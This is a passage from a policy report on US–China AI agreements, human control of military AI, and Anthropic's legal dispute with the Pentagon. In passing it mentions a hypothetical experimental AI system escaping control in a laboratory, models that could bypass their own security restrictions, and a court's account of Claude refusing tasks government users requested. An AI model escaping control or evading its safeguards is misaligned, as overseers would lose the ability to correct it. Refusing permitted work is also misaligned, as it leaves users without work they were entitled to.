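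Recent events suggest that the two governments would still reject a court's authority over their security. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Vows Campaign to End ICC 'Threat' to Americans* (2026) reported that the United States had announced a campaign that year against the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences. In a declaration adopted in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin also warned the court not to exceed its authority, according to Open Magazine's *'A nuclear war cannot be won'* (2026). Either country would probably react the same way if a court ordered it to stop a military AI project.

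### How hard it should be to leave an AI agreement

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, considers how an agreement to limit AI should end. In the main scenario, the NATO countries and China cap the computing power that developers may use to train a model, while some less advanced countries do not join. No member can switch off another's chips, so the main penalty for a breach is a damaged reputation.

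Such a cap can end well, because the danger has fallen, or badly, because a member wants to leave while the danger remains. Finke looks for conditions that make the good ending more likely and judges them mainly by how well they track the real danger, then by how much freedom they leave each state, and then by how easily everyone can verify them. The table gives Finke's ratings.

| What would loosen or end the cap | Tracks the danger | Leaves states free | Can be verified |
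|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing specified in advance | Medium | Low | High |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High |
| A member's claim of extraordinary events | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparation | High | Medium | Medium |
| An absence of AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High |

A fixed date is clear, but developers could spend the months before it preparing to race as soon as it passed. Progress in safety research is a better guide, but researchers do not agree on how much would be enough. A record without incidents might only show that today's capped models are safe, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause an incident.

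Finke therefore proposes a five-year cap. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising it, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. Member governments would then have to accept those conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it.

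The four-month notice period is meant for a case in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the members and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began could leave before the data centre was ready. Four months is fairly short, since about 72 percent of the 86 agreements in an earlier study required longer notice, but it would be too long if data centres could be built faster.

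If every capable country joined, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because of the relative success of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty. The treaty is weak support for this because it let any member end it from 1936 on two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, at the first effective opportunity, and the limits expired two years later.

Finke's plan also has a weakness that New START exposes. A government that wanted to end the cap could do so without withdrawing or cheating, by rejecting every proposed condition and every extension until the five years ran out. Finke suggests that a smaller group of members could approve the next phase, but the United States and China would probably each insist on belonging to that group, which would bring back the same problem.

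Making an agreement easy to leave helps to win signatures because governments risk less by joining. But if the agreement depends on two countries, either can end it by leaving. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 10 percent chance of leaving in any year. The chance that both are still members after five years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If making it harder to leave cut the yearly chance to 2 percent, the figure would be 82 percent. But this would not help if one of them refused to sign because it feared being trapped.

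Making an agreement hard to leave can also lead a member to cheat, which is usually more dangerous for its rival than an open departure. In Gan's model of a paused AI race, the leader could learn of a follower's secret breach too late to respond. A follower that honoured a four-month notice period would warn the leader before exceeding the cap. The leader could then give its own notice within days, so the cap would end without either side gaining much of a head start.

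However, a government that can easily leave a treaty may still cheat. Russia could have left the INF Treaty on six months' notice, but it built the banned 9M729 missile while still a party to it. A withdrawal clause discourages cheating only if a government expects others to catch a breach in time, and inspections under the treaty had ended years before the missile appeared.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes much further than Finke's plan, because a departing member would have to give up its large groups of AI chips. Losing them would slow its return to AI development, much as destroying American missiles delayed new deployments after 2019. But a government is most likely to leave when it feels threatened, and few would promise in advance to give up their chips at such a moment.

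Members could build in some of that delay from the start, for example by keeping spare chips in monitored storage or postponing new data centres. Any country that left, lawfully or not, would then need time to restart. Washington and Beijing would almost certainly insist on a right to withdraw, so negotiators would probably gain more by lengthening that restart time than by tightening the withdrawal clause.

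## What current AI agreements ask of governments in security matters

No AI treaty in force limits what the United States or China may build or use for its own security, so neither has yet needed to get out of one. The binding AI rules exclude security matters, and the texts that cover armed forces are only political commitments.

### Binding rules with security exemptions

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets binding rules for companies and public bodies in all member countries, but Article 2(3) exempts AI systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on a system's purpose rather than its owner, so it covers targeting software that a private contractor builds only for armies, but not a product sold to both an army and a tax office. The Act begins to apply to a military system if an army passes it on to the ordinary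 police.

The EU left security out of the AI Act because its treaties make national security the responsibility of each member state. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled, in a dispute over phone and internet records, that a government cannot escape EU law just by saying that a measure protects national security. Judges might therefore ask whether a claimed military purpose is real. If it is, the Act does not limit the system, however dangerous it is.

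The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes "matters relating to national defence" altogether. It also says a party "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities that protect national security, on the understanding that the party still respects international law and its own democratic institutions. An intelligence agency that uses AI for surveillance must therefore still obey older human rights treaties, but its government need not apply the AI treaty to that work. The United States signed on the first day, under President Joe Biden, but has not ratified the treaty. China has not signed.

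In 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on safe AI in March and a Chinese-led resolution on AI for development in July. Each government supported the other's resolution, and both resolutions cover only the "non-military domain". Excluding armed forces from general AI rules is one of the few points on which the two governments have always agreed.

### Declarations on military AI

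Some declarations do deal with armed forces. None is legally binding, and the two countries have joined fewer of them over time.

| Text | What it asks of governments | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Use military AI responsibly and keep discussing it | Joined | Joined |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, 2023 | Test systems, review their legality, train users and be able to switch systems off | Wrote it | Not joined |
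| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Keep people responsible for military AI and in control of nuclear weapons use | Joined | Refused |
| Declaration at A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Follow 20 principles for military AI | Refused | Refused |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | Allow outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious incidents | Not joined | Not joined |

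The 2023 American declaration is the most practical of the military texts. It calls for governments to have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses and to build systems that people can shut down if they behave in unintended ways. A careful military would want most of these measures anyway, and the declaration does not provide for inspectors or reports. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña meeting signed the separate text presented there.

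France and five other countries launched the Paris Call on 9 November 2026 with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It has no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), but the United States and China still did not join.

The talks most likely to produce a treaty on military AI are about autonomous weapons. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, including China and the United States, have held formal expert talks in Geneva since 2017. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block a result. In 2019 they endorsed eleven principles, including that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, but the principles are not binding.

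In November 2025, 156 countries voted in a UN committee for a resolution urging the Geneva group to finish the elements of a possible agreement. The United States voted against it and China abstained. The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon's Bet on Autonomous Warfare* reports that Washington has cited the need to stay ahead of China and Russia as a reason for not supporting a resolution on the subject.

The two governments also define autonomous weapons differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that countries have not agreed on a definition for use in international talks. *Defining Autonomy*, from the US think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains that the Pentagon considers a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

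In 2022 China proposed a much narrower category of "unacceptable" weapons. Their features include acting without human control from start to finish, being impossible to stop, killing indiscriminately and learning beyond what their makers expect. If a ban covered only weapons with all these features, it would require almost no restraint, because few armies would want such weapons. China could then support the ban while building weapons that the Pentagon would call autonomous.

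### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi made the first AI commitment between the United States and China when they met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese accounts of the meeting used matching language, so neither government can easily deny what it promised.

The Lima promise required little of the United States, which had already gone further on its own. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, it promised to keep a person "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles, and a president with ten minutes to respond believed it and ordered a launch, that order would comply with the Lima statement even though a machine's mistake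 had caused the war.

China also gave up little. It has long promised never to use nuclear weapons first, so it has less reason than most nuclear powers to want an automatic launch. But in May 2024 an American official had publicly asked China and Russia to state that humans would control nuclear launches, and China had not previously made such a statement with the United States.

American law may come to include the same limit. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would bar the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Congress would then have some power to hold a president to the limit, while China has no comparable check on its leader.

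### The AI talks and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials held one formal meeting on AI before Trump returned to office, in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi discussed a new dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. On 20 September, after meeting the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said the dialogue now existed and might meet again in about two months. Bessent also said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

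The Chinese government confirmed the talks but described their purpose more broadly. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’* that, in the Chinese account of the White House summit on 24 September, Xi said the two countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. Misuse usually means harm by criminals or other third parties, which is an easier subject than either government's own conduct.

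The date when the American proposal became an agreement is less clear. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that Trump and Xi had agreed in September to create an urgent channel for AI incidents, but that the details were still open on 19 November. Trump's public position also conflicted with his Treasury secretary's diplomacy. Two days before the September summit, he told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and on the morning of the summit he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice).

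Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told The Straits Times that the channel could become the first US–China mechanism for managing an AI crisis. He argued that the two governments would only have to admit that they share some vulnerabilities, and would not need to trust each other first. They would need to name contact points, agree on categories of incident and set emergency procedures.

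A government that uses the channel has to admit an embarrassing failure and may reveal what its systems can do. It gains most from reporting an incident when the rival is likely to notice it anyway and could mistake it for an attack. For example, if an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, a quick call from Washington might prevent retaliation. Washington would have much less reason to call if an experimental system escaped control inside an American laboratory and did no damage abroad.

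Contact between the two governments has failed in past emergencies. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the US defence secretary. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, pointed out that the plan also does not include the AI companies, which would usually know about an incident before their governments did.

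### The understanding reached in Shenzhen

The Shenzhen understanding of 19 November 2026 would reach further into military affairs than anything before it, but there is no agreed text. VOA reported that neither government included it in a written statement after the talks. The American account comes from a television interview in which, according to Reuters, Bessent described the understanding in three ways. He said that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should be launched without a person involved. The first description covers every military decision AI makes, while the other two cover only major actions or operations.

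HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* summarises the Chinese account of Xi's meeting with Trump. In that account, Xi called in general terms for keeping AI under human control. This could include armed forces, but the account presents it as Xi's proposal, not as something he and Trump agreed on.

According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, Trump told reporters the next day that the two leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and said separately that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. What counts as compliance therefore depends on how each government interprets a few ordinary words.

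| Words in the American account | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Major" | Starting a war or using nuclear weapons | Any attack that might kill people or provoke retaliation |
| "Launched" | The rule applies only when an operation begins | The rule applies to every later escalation too |
| "Involved" | A commander approves the operation, and software chooses the targets | A person with enough time and information judges each target |

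Automatic defences are a problem for a strict reading. Many American and Chinese warships carry guns that can detect and shoot at an incoming missile by themselves, because a crew might have only seconds to respond. Neither navy would give them up. But the same need for speed could justify automatic defence against a swarm of drones, and then automatic strikes on the sites that launched them. Software might then be escalating a battle even though no single action looked major.

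Under a loose reading, by contrast, an army could make a thousand small strikes in a day and say that none was a major action. It could also get one general's approval for the whole campaign and leave the rest to software. A cyberattack on a port or power grid might not count at all, although it could do more damage than a bomb.

Human involvement may also mean little in practice. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery near the Iraqi border shot down a British Tornado aircraft and killed both crew members. The system had classified the plane as an enemy missile. Its operators had about a minute to decide, and they fired. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds reviewing a target in Gaza that an AI system had recommended. The Israeli military disputed this account and said its analysts checked targets independently.

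Careful review would not always need many people. One officer handling 1,000 recommendations in a twelve-hour shift would have about 43 seconds for each, while seven officers sharing the work could spend about five minutes on each. An army that wanted real human judgement could therefore have it when the targets could wait. Requiring that judgement would be a serious military disadvantage only when a delay might lose the battle, and an army would be most tempted to drop the rule then.

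### Who could check, and what a breach would look like

Neither government has named anyone to check compliance with the Shenzhen understanding. Satellite images can show how many drones are deployed but not whether a person approved a strike. Intelligence agencies might intercept orders or recruit an officer who knows how a command centre works. But in many systems the difference between a supervised weapon and an autonomous one is a software setting, which soldiers can change after any inspection.

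The Pentagon does not always know how closely it will supervise its own AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three of these projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems once they were in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but if the officials in charge do not know, a foreign government is unlikely to learn the answer from outside.

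The clearest breach would be a large attack in which software chose the timing and targets without a commander's approval. A rival might suspect this if the attacking forces reacted faster than people could, but the attacker would hold the records that could prove it and could add a commander's approval to them afterwards. The two countries would probably already be at war, and a broken promise about AI would be a minor grievance by comparison.

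A breach could also develop gradually. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on machine recommendations. This could happen without any leader ordering a violation, and while each government's policy was still to keep people involved.

Published military rules are the best evidence available in peacetime. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and most autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval before formal development, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The word "appropriate" can be interpreted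 broadly. CSIS argues that the Pentagon still applies the directive mainly to drones and missiles, while the software that assigns targets to them increasingly makes the important choice.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. If the new version drops the requirement for human judgement, Beijing will have public evidence that Washington is moving away from what Bessent described. China publishes no comparable directive that Washington could check for such a change. This makes China harder to assess, but it does not show that the Chinese military supervises its weapons less than the US military does.

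### Plans for faster wars

Both armed forces are preparing to use more autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, that would build and supply drones and robotic systems for the whole US military. The United States has only 11 combatant commands and created the last one in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The new command would have some of the powers of a separate armed service, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*.

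The Pentagon continued planning an Autonomous Warfare Command after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported new guidance in early December. The Pentagon wants to propose a commander by early January and establish the command by October 2027, but support in Congress is uncertain, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. CSIS reports that an existing Pentagon group for autonomous warfare started with $225 million in late 2025 and that the budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion.

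The command would not break the Shenzhen understanding, because a person can still launch an operation that uses thousands of autonomous drones. But it could greatly increase the number of people needed to follow a strict reading, under which a person must judge every target. According to CSIS, each small attack drone in Ukraine can need between three and six people, and software is the only way to reduce that number. A military that buys drones to use fewer people will not want to promise to follow the strict reading.

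China also plans to make more military use of AI, though fewer details are public. Its 2019 defence white paper described war as moving towards "intelligentised" forms, and Xi told the Communist Party congress in 2022 that the country should develop unmanned, intelligent combat forces faster. Liao said the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions more quickly than its opponents. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment from 2020 and estimated that China's armed forces spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. That estimate is old, and the sample did not include secret contracts.

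China also has reasons to keep people in charge. Another study from the same centre, published in 2024, found that Chinese defence experts writing in military journals worried that AI was unreliable and could escalate a conflict. The Communist Party insists on tight political control of the armed forces and would not readily let software start a war. Neither military has said how much it would let software decide once a war had begun.

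### Empty promises or first steps

These promises can be read as empty, because no one can check them and each commits both governments to something they already wanted. A good precedent is the promise Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin made in Beijing in June 1998 not to aim their nuclear missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could verify it, and either could have reversed it within minutes. It led to no stricter limit on the two arsenals, and China's has since grown several times over.

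Barack Obama and Xi made a more demanding promise in September 2015, when they agreed that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for their companies' benefit. The American security firm FireEye found that Chinese intrusions had fallen, but that the decline had begun more than a year before the deal. By 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking the promise, which China denied. A promise about human involvement is harder to verify, because hacking victims can examine their own computers for evidence, while no one outside a command centre can check whether humans are involved.

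On a more hopeful reading, rivals usually begin with modest promises and add stricter terms once they have some practice. In 1971 Washington and Moscow agreed to tell each other about accidents that might set off a nuclear weapon. In September 1987 they agreed to set up permanent centres for exchanging messages about nuclear risks. That December they signed a treaty to eliminate intermediate-range missiles, and they used the centres to send the treaty's official notices. A channel for AI incidents could later carry declarations of large training runs in a similar way.

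But the willingness to destroy missiles came mainly from changes in Moscow, not from the centres. The ban on biological weapons shows that a weak agreement can also stay weak, since its members have not added inspectors in more than fifty years. In the two years after Lima, Washington and Beijing extended their promise from nuclear weapons to major military actions, but the newer promise is vaguer, and only the American account clearly includes it.

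The hopeful reading therefore fits the incident channel better than the Shenzhen understanding. Using the channel would give each government evidence of whether the other answers, how quickly, and whether its report matches what outsiders can see. A promise about human involvement produces no comparable evidence in peacetime, however long both sides keep it.

The two governments could easily improve the Shenzhen understanding by writing it down and exchanging lists of decisions that only a person may make. This would not reveal how either army's software works or prove that either was following its list. But each could train its officers to the same rule, and neither could say later that the promise had never covered its armed forces.

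## How the United States treats limits on its own use of AI

Neither the Shenzhen understanding nor any American statute clearly bars the US military from using AI in fully autonomous weapons. For about two years, a contract barred such use of Anthropic's Claude, a widely used model. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to drop this limit, and in early 2026 the Trump administration tried to exclude the company from government and defence work.

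### Two limits in a contract

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The terms allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

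Both limits were Anthropic's terms rather than law. The Pentagon had agreed to them, but Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them. If Anthropic had learned of a breach, it could have sued or withheld new models.

Anthropic's chief executive defended the two limits on different grounds in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that today's models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets with no person involved. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable. On mass surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind. Agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

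In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, which extended the demand to Anthropic's competitors.

The Pentagon had a serious argument, since voters cannot remove a chief executive as they can a president, and a commander needs to know that a tool will work. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception. An officer facing incoming missiles would hardly have time to wait for a company to answer. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, stressed the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control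 over lawful military uses. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond the two limits.

However, "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because the executive branch writes many of the rules. A Pentagon directive requires human judgement over the use of force, and the department can change that directive without asking Congress, but it needed Anthropic's consent to change the contract.

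The two limits do not seem to have hindered the Pentagon much. Amodei wrote that, to his knowledge, neither had slowed the military's use of Claude. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over his department. He seems to have objected more to a supplier setting the limits than to the limits themselves. The limit on weapons might have hindered the Pentagon more later, as the planned Autonomous Warfare Command took shape.

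### The designations

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", meaning a supplier whose products endanger the military's systems, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the limits. That 1950 law lets the president direct companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei noted that Hegseth was threatening to label Anthropic a danger while also treating Claude as essential.

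Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. Trump and Hegseth announced their response on social media the next day, and the Pentagon sent two formal designations in early March. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that the designations rested on separate laws, and that challenges under one of them go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts.

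| Measure | What it did | What the courts decided |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | San Francisco judge blocked it |
| Hegseth's order, 27 February | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | San Francisco judge struck it down |
| Designation under section 3252, a defence procurement law | Excluded Anthropic from contracts for national security systems | San Francisco judge struck it down |
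| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Excluded Claude from Pentagon systems and defence contract work | Washington appeals court upheld it |

The designation letter was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. But the announcement had already led federal agencies to begin cutting off access the same day, and more than a hundred business customers to contact Anthropic with worries about working with it. The company estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

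Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". Whether or not he was right, Anthropic's refusal could not stop the Pentagon from buying similar models from other companies.

### Two courts, opposite answers

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims and called the broad measures against it "illegal and baseless". She found that Anthropic did not fit Section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk, which is the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The law also did not let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. It required him to determine that milder measures would not work, but the record did not show which ones the Pentagon had considered.

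Michael set out the government's entire rationale in a four-page memo, in which he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has it, and the government backed away from the claim.

The remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic, and Lin concluded that this distrust came mainly from the company's public criticism. In a memo dated 2 March, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", but on 4 March he wrote to Amodei about the contract that "we are very close here". Lin did not believe that officials would seek a deal with a company they considered a saboteur. She ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth Amendment by giving it no chance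 to respond beforehand.

The Washington court upheld the other designation by two to one on 25 September. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for considering Claude a risk. Anthropic trains some restrictions into its models, which had stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

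The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on AI policy. The majority wrote that the president and the secretary of war must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a threat to national security. In her view, Congress wrote the law to address dangers such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

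Differences between the two laws explain part of the disagreement. Section 3252 refers to an "adversary", while the 2018 law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The Washington majority read "manipulate" to include ordinary control over a product. On that reading, the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

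The courts also disagreed about the facts. Lin's order says that a model cannot change by itself after delivery and that the Pentagon tests each new one before using it. It traces one set of refusals to a public health agency's use of the ordinary commercial version of Claude, a problem Anthropic worked to fix. The Washington majority was right that a company could train a restriction into a future model, and no test can cover every situation in a war, but this is true of any supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined Katsas's opinion, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the oral argument in May. The government conceded in the San Francisco case that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Anthropic differed mainly in having said openly which uses it wanted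 to prevent.

The finding of retaliation is most convincing for the broadest measures, because a failed negotiation explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude but not why a company that sells boots to the army should be unable to use Claude for its accounts.

Both rulings remain in effect. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and defence contract work, and it told Lin in July that it would finish removing Claude by 30 September, according to FedScoop's *Record ‘has gotten worse for the government’ in Anthropic dispute, judge says*. The rest of the government may still use Claude. In October Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The government's appeal in the San Francisco case was still open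 in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

### When security leads to stricter control

The same administration has also restricted AI models because it thought they were too dangerous. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing the danger that they could bypass their own security restrictions (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*). The Commerce Department's action on 12 June forced Anthropic to withdraw both models, its two most advanced. They returned on 1 July, after the company and the government agreed on safeguards.

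An executive order issued that month set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. But *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, argues that the government is now licensing models in practice. Officials had shown that they could force a company to withdraw a model, and at their request OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. A developer that refused a voluntary review would therefore have to consider how the government might respond. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge what officials look for.

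The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, has tried to slow AI companies' research on cryptography. In early December The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this work and leave any more of it to a small team in contact with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their AI had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against using their models to develop new attacks.

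The pause the NSA requested would give the owners of vulnerable systems time to repair them, but it could also let the agency exploit the same weaknesses against other countries. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

These measures restrict companies, foreigners and criminals, but not the government's own use of AI. The executive order even gives officials access to new models before the public. The June controls show that Washington can, without a new law, stop an American company from offering a model, so a president who wanted to honour an international limit on commercial AI would have some of the power needed. Enforcing a limit on the Pentagon or the NSA would be harder, because those agencies can cite national security as a reason for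 an exception.

### Warrantless wiretapping after 2001

The Pentagon's demand to be allowed any lawful use of AI also does not specify who decides what is lawful. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a few government lawyers decided what was lawful in secret.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA, generally required the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence. Congress passed it after investigators found that earlier administrations had spied on activists and political opponents. Officials who deliberately wiretapped without legal authority could go to prison.

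On 4 October 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept calls and emails between the United States and other countries without court orders if it believed one of the parties was linked to al-Qaeda or an associated group. The programme, known as Stellar Wind, also collected records of Americans' phone calls and internet use in bulk. Bush renewed it about every 45 days.

FISA had an emergency procedure that let the attorney general approve a wiretap before going to the court, but officials argued that even this was too slow. John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, wrote in November 2001 that FISA could not restrict the president's power to conduct warrantless searches that protected national security. After the programme became public, the department relied more on the argument that Congress had implicitly permitted the wiretaps when it authorised military force against those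 responsible for the attacks.

The first serious resistance came from inside the government. In March 2004 the Justice Department's new legal advisers concluded that part of the programme had no sound legal basis, and James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to approve its renewal. Two White House officials went to the hospital to ask the attorney general, John Ashcroft, to overrule Comey, but he would not. Bush renewed the programme anyway. He changed it only after Comey, the FBI director Robert Mueller and others prepared to resign, but the wiretapping continued.

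The New York Times revealed the wiretapping in December 2005, having held the story for about a year after the administration asked it not to publish. In 2006 a judge in Detroit ruled the programme unconstitutional. An appeals court threw out that case the next year because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had listened to them. In 2010 another judge ruled for an Islamic charity and its lawyers, but an appeals court overturned that ruling in 2012 because FISA did not let them claim damages from the government. The courts never issued a final ruling on whether the president had broken the law.

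In January 2007 the administration put the wiretapping under the special court's supervision. In 2008 Congress changed FISA, repeating that the president had to follow the procedures it had set. But the new law also legalised much of what Bush had done without the court. It let the NSA collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate court order for each target, even when the foreigners were talking to Americans. The court would review the general rules each year. Congress also protected phone companies from lawsuits over the help they had given.

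The security gain is hard to establish. Inspectors general from five agencies reported in 2009 that most intelligence officials they interviewed had difficulty naming specific counterterrorism successes that the programme had directly contributed to.

The Stellar Wind case weakens Dodge's claim that the separation of powers makes deliberate cheating nearly impossible in the United States. The programme violated no arms control treaty, but it bypassed a criminal statute, and the public did not learn of it for more than four years. American checks eventually exposed and changed it, whereas the Soviet biological weapons programme was exposed and changed only after defections and political collapse.

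### Who can stop an override

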